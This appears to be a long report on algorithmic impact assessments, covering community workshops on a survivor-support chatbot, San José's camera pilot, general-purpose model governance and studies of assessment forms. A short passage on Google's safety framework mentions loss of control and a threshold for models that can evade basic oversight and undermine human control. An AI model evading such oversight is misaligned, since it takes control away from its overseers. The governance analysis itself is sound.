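Data & Society launched its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab in May 2023. One of the lab's first partners was Kwanele, a South African nonprofit now called Gender Rights in Tech. Kwanele helps survivors of gender-based violence report it and seek justice. Its staff gave one-to-one support over WhatsApp but could not help everyone, especially after hours, so it developed Zuzi, a web chatbot based on a version of GPT-4. Zuzi was mainly meant to explain how to get legal help, seek a prosecution or file for a protection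 order.

According to Data & Society's *Pilot 2 Case Report* (2025), 27 people took part in the assessment, which ran from November 2023 to February 2024. They included eight social workers and service providers, seven AI researchers and students, six survivors, two members of the police, two members of the LGBTIAQ+ community, and Kwanele staff. Kwanele invited participants from its own community. The report does not mention whether they were paid.

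The participants met online for two two-hour workshops. Mozilla Foundation's *Evaluating LLMs Through a Federated Scenario Writing Approach* describes the workshops, which a Mozilla researcher led. In the first, small groups wrote stories about a fictional person who turns to the chatbot for help. They imagined what this person would ask and which answers would be useful. Then the story took an unexpected turn, and the group discussed what could go wrong. In the second workshop, participants invented their own characters and tried the characters' questions on Zuzi. Using fictional characters let survivors draw on what they knew without having to tell their own stories.

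Participants found that Zuzi sometimes went in circles and struggled with local slang, which any tester could have noticed. Other problems were apparent only to people who knew how abuse works. People often share devices at home, and an abuser may check a survivor's phone, delete conversations or notice that the survivor is using it more. Participants considered advice such as "talk to someone you trust" condescending, because a survivor may have nobody to trust and may depend on the abuser for money. One person felt that the chatbot's probing questions were like a police interrogation. Zuzi also told users not to share personal details, then asked where they were so that it could recommend services.

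A lawyer checking Zuzi's answers would have missed most of this, because a correct explanation of protection orders can still endanger someone if their abuser reads it.

Participants also saw benefits. Some valued getting help without having to speak to a counsellor, and one compared the system to "an older sister with legal knowledge".

Kwanele committed to modest changes, such as more readable answers, better definitions of abuse and consent, and a review of how Zuzi handles questions about local services. It also discussed asking for less location data, but made no formal changes during the assessment. Data & Society found that Kwanele mostly wanted feedback its developers could use to improve the model, whereas some participants doubted that AI was the right tool for survivors at all, a concern that better answers would not resolve.

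Withdrawing a chatbot is a realistic option. Hussain and Spencer report in *Chatbots and the Complexities of Delivering AI-enabled Support to Survivors* that Chayn, another nonprofit that supports survivors, took down its chatbot in 2020 after a three-year pilot. But without Zuzi, someone who needs legal information at two in the morning may have nobody to ask. The participants' doubts were therefore a reason to compare Zuzi with other kinds of night-time help, but not necessarily to abandon it.

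### San José's street cameras

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to evaluate whether AI could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove through one district, and companies used the images to train software to recognise potholes, illegal dumping and blocked bike lanes. The companies also trained it to recognise tents and vehicles with people living in them (Young and Kneese, 2025, *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*).

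City officials said they wanted to know where to send homeless outreach teams, and that they were not sharing information with the police during the pilot. The Star's *This US city is using AI to detect homeless camps* (2024) put the software's accuracy at about 70% for lived-in recreational vehicles and only 10% to 15% for lived-in cars.

Data & Society's lab was already working with the city's digital privacy office on an assessment. They recruited through community organisations, and the residents the lab heard from worked mainly on immigrant rights. The city itself contacted organisations representing homeless people. Young and Kneese do not report how many people took part, whether they were paid or whether any of them lived in a vehicle.

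Residents wanted to know what the system was for. Many feared that the city would use it to penalise people instead of helping them find housing. They also asked whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waits for shelter, problems that no change to the software could fix.

During the assessment, The Guardian reported on the pilot on its front page, and the public reaction was fierce. According to Young and Kneese, the city then dropped the plan to detect tents and lived-in vehicles and concentrated on road safety. They think the article influenced this decision more than the assessment did, although many of the same concerns appeared in both. The assessment did help the city choose the new purpose, since residents had named road safety as a priority.

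It is unclear how complete the change was. City of San José's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot* gives potholes, leaf piles and abandoned vehicles as examples of obstructions, but *San Jose pilot program using AI to detect roadway obstructions* (Dorsey, 2025) still includes lived-in vehicles among the things the city was trying to clear from the roads. Even if the city no longer looks for lived-in vehicles, software that cannot tell them from empty ones may report them as abandoned.

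The city could act against people living in vehicles without AI. *San José to Launch Pilot Program Addressing Oversized and Lived-in Vehicles*, from the Office of Mayor Matt Mahan, describes a manual count that found just over 900 oversized and probably lived-in vehicles. The city used the count to plan 40 tow-away zones. The count has no known connection to the AI pilot, but it shows that residents had good reason to ask about enforcement.

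### How a recorded impact drifts from the harm

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues argued in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) that the people who take part in an assessment construct its "impacts". Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* summarises their conclusion as a demand that affected communities help construct those impacts.

In the paper by Watkins and colleagues, the same five researchers explain their warning that recorded impacts can diverge from the harms people experience. What an institution records depends on who answers to whom. They divide accountability into five parts: an actor that reports on its system, a forum that judges the report, the relationship between the two, the criteria and the consequences. A software company that reports to city engineers is likely to be judged mainly on accuracy, whereas people who sleep in their cars would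 probably ask it how many of them had lost their cars.

Suppose people are living in 200 cars in one district of San José. The first version of the software finds 30 of the cars, and an improved version finds 180. An assessor who records missed cars as the impact will report that the problem has shrunk from 170 to 20. If the city sends outreach workers, the improvement is real because more people are offered help. But if it sends tow trucks, 180 households could lose their homes instead of 30, even though the recorded impact has improved.

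Residents corrected for this by asking what the city would do with the results. An institution can still turn a concern back into something it finds easier to measure. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania wanted to identify children at high risk of abuse and offer their families support. It tried simplifying its model, but this did little for people's trust. Erin Dalton, the county's human services director, said they cared more about whether the service would treat them with respect and provide things like diapers and meals, according to an event summary in GSA's *Open Government in Action* (2024).

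A family living in a car loses its home when the car is towed, whether or not anyone records it, so harm is not a matter of opinion even if people construct impacts. Participants in an assessment also construct impacts, and they bring their own interests. San José's later outreach targeted groups such as bicycle clubs, according to Arias of the nonprofit US Ignite. That makes sense for a project about bike lanes, but cyclists may see a parked van as an obstruction even when someone lives in it.

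### Finding people who do not know they are affected

Data & Society has turned its experience into a free toolkit for city staff, nonprofits and companies. The toolkit's method for finding affected people starts with the technology, because people who have never heard of a system will not volunteer to discuss it. The *Outreach Plan* tells staff to search for earlier evidence that the same kind of technology works badly for certain groups. For a camera system, they would learn that computer vision has been less accurate for Black people and has sometimes failed to detect people in wheelchairs. They then list the workers and residents who would suffer if the system still had those faults, add other vulnerable groups in the area, and choose at least three groups to approach.

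This is a practical way to begin, but it is better for identifying people harmed by a system's mistakes than people harmed when it works. For example, someone living in an RV in San José had more to fear from being correctly detected than from being missed. Staff should therefore also list the people who would lose something if the system worked perfectly.

Assessments can also easily miss workers whom the system might replace. In its third pilot, the lab assessed Zenith, a chatbot that offers tarot readings, astrology and relationship advice. The company behind it also runs services where people pay to chat with human psychics. Data & Society's *Pilot 3 Case Report* (2025) acknowledges that the workshops, which involved only potential users, did not address how Zenith could affect the psychics' jobs.

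### Choosing representatives

Inviting residents one by one would be hard, so the toolkit recommends going through organisations. It describes the best partners as having a direct relationship with the people they serve, full-time staff and an interest in policy. Chelsea Palacio, an information officer for San José, said at the 2024 event that trusted nonprofits and translation had worked best for the city. These organisations can reach people who would not answer a letter from city hall.

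Relying on organisations may leave people who don't have one without a voice. City staff can easily find a tenants' union with paid staff, but the people sleeping in cars on one street may not know each other. An organisation may also have views that its members do not share. City staff could ask organisations to bring members to the sessions instead of speaking for them, and could visit places such as food banks and libraries to meet people who belong to no group.

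Who runs the discussion can also affect what people say. Kwanele's own staff led the small groups that criticised Zuzi. Survivors may have felt safer with people they knew, but may also have held back for fear of offending an organisation they relied on. A neutral facilitator, with a familiar Kwanele worker in the room, might have been a reasonable compromise.

### When to hold the workshops

Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026) recommends consulting people as early as possible, ideally while an organisation is still working out what problem it wants to solve. The organisation can then choose another solution without wasting money. In San José, the cameras were on the road before the assessment was finished.

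Discussions held before a system exists can miss problems that appear only in use. Participants discovered by using Zuzi that it gave contradictory privacy advice. Before it existed, they could have said that privacy mattered but could not have found the contradiction. An organisation therefore needs at least two rounds, one on whether to build the system and another on a working version. That version may still change. In one of the lab's projects, the product changed dramatically twenty minutes before the first workshop.

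The toolkit's standard programme has three sessions of about 90 minutes. The first teaches participants the basics of AI, and the second covers the system being assessed. In the third, staff present their analysis and ask for comments, so participants can object if the organisation has misunderstood or weakened what they said.

Data & Society's *Session 2 Run of Show* gives a timetable for the second session. City staff present the system for five to seven minutes. Participants then have ten minutes for first reactions and 15 minutes each for hopes, concerns and expectations. The suggested questions about expectations cover how the city will use the data, who can see it, how long the city will keep it and how it will protect people. These are good questions, but they are worded as if the city will go ahead. A facilitator could also ask whether the city should use the system at all.

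### Whether participants can refuse

None of the three pilots is known to have given participants a veto. Data & Society's *The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* (2024) reports that the lab itself often did not have the final say.

The results at Zenith show what can happen without one. The lab recruited 28 undergraduates at a private university in San Francisco, most of them media studies students in the same class. They worried about privacy, emotional dependency and what the chatbot would do if a user mentioned self-harm. The company, which belonged to a private equity firm and wanted to launch quickly, treated the workshops mainly as user testing. It kept refining the chatbot's personalities and planned to let users unlock new ones over time so that they would keep coming back. The students had in effect helped to improve the product, but the company did not address their main objections.

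A veto would prevent this, but it would give a few people a lot of power over others. The six survivors in the Zuzi workshops came from Kwanele's network. If they had rejected the chatbot, a survivor in a remote village who wanted to use it would have had no say either. Amsterdam's Participation Council had a stronger claim to speak for welfare recipients, since its job was to advise on welfare, but the city could still overrule it.

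An organisation can give participants some power short of a veto. It could publish their objections and be required to answer each one before going ahead. It could also leave the final decision to a body independent of the developer, as the NHS design does with its data access committee. This would work best if the committee had to give reasons for approving a project that most of the patients opposed. A veto is easier to justify when the system affects only the participants, as with software that a housing cooperative wants to install in its own building.

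Consultation without formal power can still have some effect. Zenith's product manager said the researchers' documentation had been useful "as leverage in internal discussions", although it had not stopped the company from putting profit first. Some of the lab's partners said its presence allowed them to refuse a project or slow it down. But the lab also worries that its involvement could make a harmful system look respectable.

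Young and Kneese recommend that assessors report directly to senior decision-makers, hold public sessions and work with journalists. San José officials told them that publishing the assessment earlier would have answered some of the concerns in the Guardian article. But a company that expects its assessors to brief reporters may refuse them access, so a legal duty to consult would be more reliable than waiting for companies to invite assessors in.

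### Small and unrepresentative panels

Panels of 27 people in South Africa or 28 students in San Francisco do not represent everyone a chatbot could affect. This matters less when the purpose is to discover harms, because an assessor needs only one person who knows about a harm to discover it. Suppose one survivor in ten has a partner who checks her phone. If Kwanele had picked six survivors at random, the chance that at least one had this problem would have been 47%, compared with 94% for 27 survivors. Social workers improve the odds further, because each has met many survivors.

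The calculation fails if some people have no chance of being invited. The workshops were in English, and the lab did not consult children or rural survivors outside Kwanele's immediate network, although many of the scenarios involved children. Inviting 100 more people from the same network would have done little to fill these gaps. A separate workshop for a missing group is a better use of the money. Kwanele's team did something similar at another point in Zuzi's development by holding a workshop with sex workers, according to Gender Links, a Southern African women's rights organisation.

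Small panels are much less suited to measuring how common a problem is or whether most people want a system. The toolkit states that its method does not quantify a system's effects. If five of six survivors like Zuzi, Kwanele has learned little about survivors in general. But if one of the six explains how an abuser could find the conversation, Kwanele has a problem to fix and can use a survey to find out how many people share it.

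### Cost and fatigue

The toolkit recommends two 90-minute sessions with each partner organisation, in an accessible room with interpreters, snacks and childcare. It also recommends gift cards for participants and a fee for the organisation. Suppose a city works with three organisations and 12 people from each, and gives each person a $50 gift card per session, for a total of $3,600. If each organisation gets $1,000 and each of the six sessions costs $400 for interpreters, food and childcare, the full cost is $9,000, plus staff time. These prices are invented, but they suggest the direct costs would be small compared with the €500,000 Amsterdam spent on Smart Check.

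Staff time is harder to limit. Almost all the lab's pilots took far longer than it expected, and some of its partners' staff lost their jobs during the work, so new people had to start again. Dalton advised making participation a core part of a project's budget. GovAI Coalition's *Community Engagement Handbook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives officials arguments to use with their superiors about democracy, money and the agency's reputation. After what happened in San José, the argument about reputation may be the most persuasive, but it could also lead an agency to consult only when it expects bad publicity.

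There is less evidence on whether people tire of being consulted, and the reports on the Zuzi and Zenith pilots do not measure it. The risk is greatest for small groups that many organisations want to hear from, such as survivors or homeless people, and it grows if nothing changes after they have spoken. Paying participants helps, and so does offering them something they want. In one of the lab's projects, city residents asked for workshops on using AI themselves, instead of only evaluating a system on the city's behalf.

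## General-purpose models without a fixed purpose

Zuzi, the chatbot for survivors of gender-based violence, ran on a version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had built for no particular task. Other organisations could use the same model to write recipes, summarise contracts or mark homework. The EU AI Act calls such models general-purpose. Their providers have a much harder time stating a purpose than a school district with a dropout score does, because other people choose most of the uses, often after release.

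### What the missing purpose takes away

Suppose a model gives a dangerously wrong answer to one in 10,000 questions about medicine doses. A recipe website that uses the model will probably never get a question about doses. A hospital whose nurses ask the model 50,000 dose questions a year can expect five dangerous answers, and a pharmacist may catch most of those. An app that takes 10 million dose questions from the public can expect 1,000 dangerous answers, with nobody to check them.

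The provider may know the error rate, but it cannot estimate the likelihood of harm from it without knowing how many people will ask and who they are. It cannot judge severity well either, since a wrong dose that is harmless to an adult may kill a newborn.

Acceptable risk is also harder to judge. The school district could compare its model with sending tutors to its weakest schools. But a general-purpose model has no single alternative, because each deployer would do something different without it, and its benefits vary just as much.

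### What providers assess instead

Some providers list the uses they foresee. According to Fortune (2025), Google and other companies committed in 2023 to a voluntary G7 code under which they would report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) expresses the hope that information on intended uses will help developers build more responsible applications. Google's first paper on its Gemini models, by the Gemini Team, described "model impact assessments" of the main benefits and harms to society. Deployers can use a list of uses to tell when they are doing something the provider did not foresee. But an entry can be as broad as "coding", which includes both a teenager's game and the software in an insulin pump.

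Other assessments start from categories of risk. In a submission to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, Google describes a map of risks to safety, privacy, security and accountability, which it uses to identify the risks relevant to a given launch. Staff who use the map may remember to consider privacy, but they will not learn from it whose privacy a particular use threatens, or how.

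A capability threshold largely avoids the question of how a model will be used. The provider assesses what the model would enable a dangerous user to do, or what the model could do by itself, and commits to extra safeguards above a set level of ability. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts as severe any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Astra could, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI kept the model but required stronger safeguards before release.

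Thresholds like these suit sudden disasters but can miss harm that builds up across many small decisions. Suppose 2,000 employers screen applicants with the same model, and each wrongly rejects 50 older people a year. The 100,000 people affected might lose well over $1 billion in wages, but OpenAI's figures would not capture the loss because there is no single incident.

Providers can also leave the assessment to deployers. NVIDIA's download page for Gemma 4, a Google model that organisations can run on their own computers, makes users responsible for integrating it safely and adding guardrails before they deploy it. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, an organisation that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, including the judgment on residual risk under Article 9. The deployer knows the system's purpose, but it may be a small charity that cannot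 examine how the model was made.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google used several of these substitutes for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in October 2026. The September announcement, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), presents the model as suited to real-world coding, knowledge work in companies and cyber defence. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, companies, scientists and consumers. These groups include nearly everyone, and some of their uses, such as a consumer asking about a rash, fall outside the three in the September announcement.

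The same day, Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the assessment in more than 90 pages. Its chapter on severe risks deals with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Independent testers took part in the work on the first three.

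The thresholds come from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which the company updated that April. It calls them "critical capability levels".

| Risk | A model reaches the critical level if it |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
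| Manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with similar results |
| Faster AI research | Has helped AI progress accelerate substantially beyond its historical rate |
| Automated AI research | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |

None of these definitions quantifies "severe". Google also tracks two lower levels. The first covers help with weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm. The second covers models that can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that they would undermine human control.

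The Argon report finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Some parts are becoming automated, but humans remain involved. Based on these findings, Argon was below both levels for AI research.

The weapons threshold describes the attackers but not the victims. That is reasonable for a biological weapon, which could kill almost anyone, but less so for manipulation, because a lonely fourteen-year-old may be much easier to manipulate than the adults who usually take part in tests. The framework covers only significant and severe risks. Google has other practices for the rest, and a job applicant treated unfairly by a deployer's software would have to rely on those.

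### Who approved the release

Under the framework, Google deems the risk of releasing a model generally acceptable if tests show that the model has reached none of the thresholds. If it has reached one, the model can go on general release only if Google judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable and "the appropriate governance function" agrees beforehand.

The framework does not identify that function. Its governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. An analysis on Substack, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment, but describes the April update as an improvement overall.

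In July 2026, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, promised that the company "would not be launching" a model that reached a critical level without appropriate safeguards. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), she added that no model had reached that level yet. But Google decides both whether a model has reached the level and whether the safeguards are appropriate.

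US federal agencies must record which official accepted the risk, even if the public never learns the name. A reader of the framework cannot tell whether the people who approved Argon's release were also responsible for the model's commercial success. Google published its safety account on the day of the release, so most outsiders had no chance to dispute it beforehand.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

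When a model reaches one of the misuse thresholds, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model and how often people have tried such misuse before. It also considers what is already available, because its release may add little risk if another company's model is as capable and has weaker safeguards.

This reasoning makes sense for a single decision, since an attacker who can get help elsewhere loses little if Google withholds its model. It works less well if every company reasons this way, because the least careful company lowers the standard for the rest and small increases in risk add up. Suppose the first company to release a dangerous capability raises the yearly chance of a major attack from 1% to 2%, and each of five later companies adds 0.2 percentage points. Each of the five can call its contribution small, but together they add as much risk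 as the first company did.

In the framework, Google also argues the opposite problem exists: some safeguards have little social value unless the whole industry adopts them. This is a good reason for governments to set common rules, but a weaker one for a company to delay safeguards until its competitors adopt them.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm that can spread through the many products built on a model. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out common steps for doing this but lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable. Providers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act, and Google has done so.

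A provider that signs must identify its model's systemic risks, including the four that Google examined for Argon. For each risk, it sets acceptance criteria in advance, usually as tiers based on what the model can do, and justifies them. It then decides whether each risk, and the overall systemic risk, is acceptable. If not, it has to take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the release or withdrawing the model, and then assess the risk again.

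The provider also has to leave a safety margin, because its testers may not have found the best way to use the model. If the provider decides that a model able to break into 50 of 100 test networks would be too dangerous without further safeguards, it might add them once the model can break into 35.

*Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample policy for an imaginary company, written by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The company compares each risk with its risk tiers before deciding whether to proceed. Another METR sample bases the judgment on test results, possible routes to harm, the scale and probability of the harm, and a margin for uncertainty.

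The company in the example could have chosen 80 networks instead of 50. The Code makes that choice harder to defend because the company has to explain its criteria to the EU's AI Office, which can question them. But residents whose hospital might lose power in a cyberattack have no part in choosing the number.

The Code has stricter requirements about who is responsible for the decision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a provider must allocate and document in its safety framework: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Google's reference to an "appropriate governance function" falls well short of this requirement, unless the company has given the AI Office a fuller description.

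### "Unreasonable risk" in New York

New York came close to setting a legal limit. In June 2025, its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill on the most capable models that would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused, for example, by a biological weapon.

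Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version drops the prohibition. From 1 January 2027, large developers must instead publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, much as a Californian law already requires. The framework must explain how the developer sets its thresholds and reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. A catastrophic risk is now a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

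The new definition covers somewhat smaller disasters, but it no longer comes with a ban. Under the original wording, New York's attorney general could have argued in court that a release was unreasonable even if the developer had followed its own policy. Under the amended law, the main question will be whether the developer followed that policy, so a lenient policy is easier to comply with than a strict one. The EU Code is between the two because it lets providers write their own criteria but forbids them to proceed as planned if they don't meet those criteria.

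Developers could fairly object that "unreasonable" gave them no way to know in advance which models they could release. Companies in Colorado made much the same complaint about "reasonable care". New York could have kept the ban and published examples, as the EU could for Article 9.

### What providers report about social effects

All these rules concentrate on disasters. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined what providers and outsiders report about more ordinary effects. It covered 186 reports that providers published when they released their models, and 248 later sources. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from outsiders, 17 came entirely from providers, and 20 contained providers' results on both their own and other companies' models.

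The researchers scored each report on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. On each topic, a report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with an unclear method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the results. Providers' reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

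That gap partly reflects how the researchers found the sources. They searched for outside studies on each topic, so nearly every study they found reported something about it. They included each provider's release report whether or not it mentioned the topic. The averages therefore don't show that outsiders are three times as thorough when both examine the same thing. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good its tests are.

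The averages for individual providers are more informative. These are some of them for four of the topics, using only reports published at release:

| Provider | Bias | Environment | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.0 | 1.13 | 1.27 | 0.67 |
| Meta | 1.5 | 2.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1.47 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Anthropic | 1.22 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
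| Mistral | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google had the highest overall average, 1.30 out of 3, among the 16 providers that the paper compares in detail. These scores predate Argon.

Outsiders have done much to fill the gap on bias, while providers have come to disclose less about it. Meta gave detailed results for its early models but mentioned bias only vaguely for its most recent one. One company employee told the researchers that, in the current political climate, bias is "something we downplay". The decline has not been steady, as the average for bias rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third.

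Environmental reporting fell much further, from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The earlier average covered only four models, but companies clearly knew how to report their energy use, and many stopped. Outsiders cannot easily estimate that energy use themselves, because they would need to know how much computing power a company used and where its data centres are.

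Reuel and colleagues attribute much of the gap in privacy reporting to a lack of reliable methods. Outside evaluations were again more detailed, although a researcher who can only send questions to a model will have trouble finding out whose personal details it memorised.

The largest gap is on labour. Of the providers' 186 reports, 15 (about 8%) mentioned the people who label data and moderate content, and outside evaluators had published almost nothing about them. An outsider cannot assess these workers' conditions without knowing how many people a company or its contractors employed, in which countries and for what tasks.

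The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product or affect business results, or "if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is, but it would explain why companies stopped publishing environmental figures they knew how to produce.

### Whether providers can assess effects on communities

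Some people argue that providers should assess a model's effects on communities before releasing it, while others think only deployers know enough to do this. The case of Zuzi partly supports both views. OpenAI could have tested how well GPT-4 understood South African slang, but it was much less likely to foresee that an abuser might read a survivor's conversation, a risk the participants in Kwanele's workshops knew from experience.

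Cost is a good reason to start with the provider. Suppose 2,000 organisations build on one model, and it costs $20,000 to test the model properly in a particular language. If each ran the test, together they would spend $40 million to learn much the same thing. Most would skip it. The provider could run the test once and retrain the model if the results were poor.

The case for leaving assessment to deployers is that a model's good test results may not hold for the product built on it. Neumann and Singh illustrate this in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) with an imaginary mental health chatbot at a company. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's software classifies the case as a crisis. The language model responds as if it were one, and the employer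 receives a formal report about ordinary stress. Testing the language model alone would not have revealed this problem.

But the deployer in that example may not see the whole system either because, as Neumann and Singh point out, each organisation in the chain usually sees only the parts it manages. The employer knows its staff and what happens to the report, but may not know how the outside software decides what counts as a crisis. Leaving the whole assessment to deployers would not solve that problem, and would miss the effects on data workers and the environment, which begin before any deployer is involved.

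The argument also fails when the provider is the deployer. Google offers Argon directly to consumers, so no other organisation can assess that use for it. Google chooses the age limits, the default settings and what the product stores about its users. Google is in much the same position as Amsterdam was with Smart Check, but its product affects a far larger and more varied group of people.

Before releasing a model, providers should assess its effects on communities wherever the results are likely to hold across many uses, and for every use they advertise or offer themselves. This includes how well the model serves different groups, what personal data it reveals, and the conditions of the people who helped make it. Deployers should assess the effects in their own setting, and providers should give them the information they need to do so. Kwanele could then have started with figures on how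 well GPT-4 understood local slang, and spent more of its two workshops on what happens when an abuser picks up the phone.

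## Tests of whether assessments find and change anything

People who recommend impact assessments usually expect that assessors will notice more harms, different assessors will reach similar conclusions, organisations will change their designs, and fewer people will be harmed. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the next. For example, an engineer may notice that a chatbot is dangerous for lonely teenagers and release it anyway. Noticing is the easiest to test, because researchers can do it in an afternoon with a form and some volunteers.

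### A form for industry researchers

*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (2024), published by the Association for Computing Machinery, describes the design of a "Societal Impact Assessment" form for computing researchers at companies. The team based its first draft on existing forms, including those of Microsoft and the Canadian government, then revised it with 25 researchers, nearly all from industry, and 16 experts on impact assessment. The seventh version has 16 questions about the project, its intended uses, its possible impact and plans for mitigation. The questions cover harm from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse and use of the research as intended.

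Fifteen interns, mostly doctoral students, at a large US technology company had a week to complete the form for a project they were working on. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, though one took 25 minutes and wrote 147 words. An intern developing technology for blind people had assumed it could do no harm. While filling in the form, the intern thought of unintended consequences and decided to change the design.

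On a five-point scale, the interns gave the form an average of 4.07 for helping them identify negative impacts and 3.67 for helping them prepare mitigations. All 15 would recommend it to other researchers, but only 7 agreed that they would use it again. Some found it too long, and others thought it did not suit their field.

These ratings are weak evidence that the form works. The study had no control group, so the interns might have noticed as much by thinking about their projects for 81 minutes without a form. The team did not analyse the answers, because that would have revealed unpublished research. Interns may also have more freedom than permanent staff. Several interns saw no practical obstacles to considering harm, whereas the researchers the team interviewed often had little say in how product teams used their work.

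One of the experts reported a "drastic improvement" in their organisation's assessments after researchers learned that managers and some senior executives would read them. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that who reads an assessment could matter as much as which questions it includes.

### Noticing what the form mentions

In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested three impact assessment forms on 38 students in a university course on AI and society. Each team of three or four used one of the forms, which came from Microsoft, the Canadian government and a council of US federal technology officials. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and half assessed a version that interviewed job applicants. Each student named the most important concerns before and after the exercise, which took one 80-minute class.

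Half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent. Their new concerns often matched the form they had used. Five students listed stereotyping for the first time, all after using Microsoft's form, which specifically mentions it. Several who used the US form, the only one of the three with a question about under-18s, began to worry about children.

This study also had no group without a form, and the researchers ran no significance tests. Some students might have changed their minds after any discussion with classmates, but that would not easily explain why the new concerns differed by form. The forms seem to have directed the students' attention, which is useful but makes it risky to leave a relevant harm off the form. One student complained that nothing in the Canadian form had made the team think about accessibility, a subject the government later added.

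An earlier trial with companies found a similar limit. In autumn 2020, Open Loop, a programme that Facebook started and supported, asked ten AI companies, most of them European, to test a draft law on impact assessment. Each assessed one of its own products, first with only the legal text and later with a guide containing examples of harms. Andrade and Kontschieder (2021), in *AI Impact Assessment*, report that most companies considered only technical risks, such as biased data and poor performance. Few considered effects on people's autonomy or wellbeing. After reading the guide, all the companies said they would change their assessments.

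The companies also had trouble judging how severe a risk was and whether the remaining risk was acceptable. This makes it hard to accept one of Andrade and Kontschieder's main recommendations from the trial, that companies' own risk assessments, instead of a fixed list of sectors or uses, should determine which rules apply to them. Companies that struggle to judge severity are poorly placed to decide how strictly the law should treat them. Facebook also had an interest in the result, since the European Commission was then preparing its AI Act.

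### Teams with and without a language model

A controlled comparison can separate the effect of an assessment aid from the effect of taking time to think. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (2024) included a generic template as a baseline, but the 13 practitioners and compliance experts in its evaluation judged a finished report. Their opinions can show whether a report is useful to readers, but not whether its writers noticed more harms.

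Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, came closer. They ran ten workshops with 54 people, some of whom could use an assistant based on the language model GPT-4.1. The assistant could give hints, suggest or refine ideas, sort them into groups and find real incidents. The teams assessed either a companion chatbot or a system that monitors kidney patients and allocates transplants, and listed these numbers of ideas:

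| | Chatbot, with assistant | Chatbot, without | Kidney system, with assistant | Kidney system, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |

Govers and colleagues report 48% more "impacts" for the chatbot. But risks account for only 16 of the 79 extra ideas, while 39 were benefits. For the kidney system, the assistant's main effect was to double the number of mitigations. (The paper gives a 22% overall increase for this system, but the totals in its table imply 41%.)

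Raters with jobs in law or AI engineering scored the ideas without knowing any real outcome. They found the assisted teams' chatbot risks more plausible and more severe, but no more original. Quality hardly differed for the kidney system. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and a newer one might know more about transplants. The raters were not transplant specialists, so they may have undervalued subtle medical points.

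The ten workshops each tested a different combination of product, discussion method and assistance, so one unusually talkative team could account for much of any difference between conditions. The experiment is still better evidence than the interns' ratings, because it had a comparison group and outsiders judged the results.

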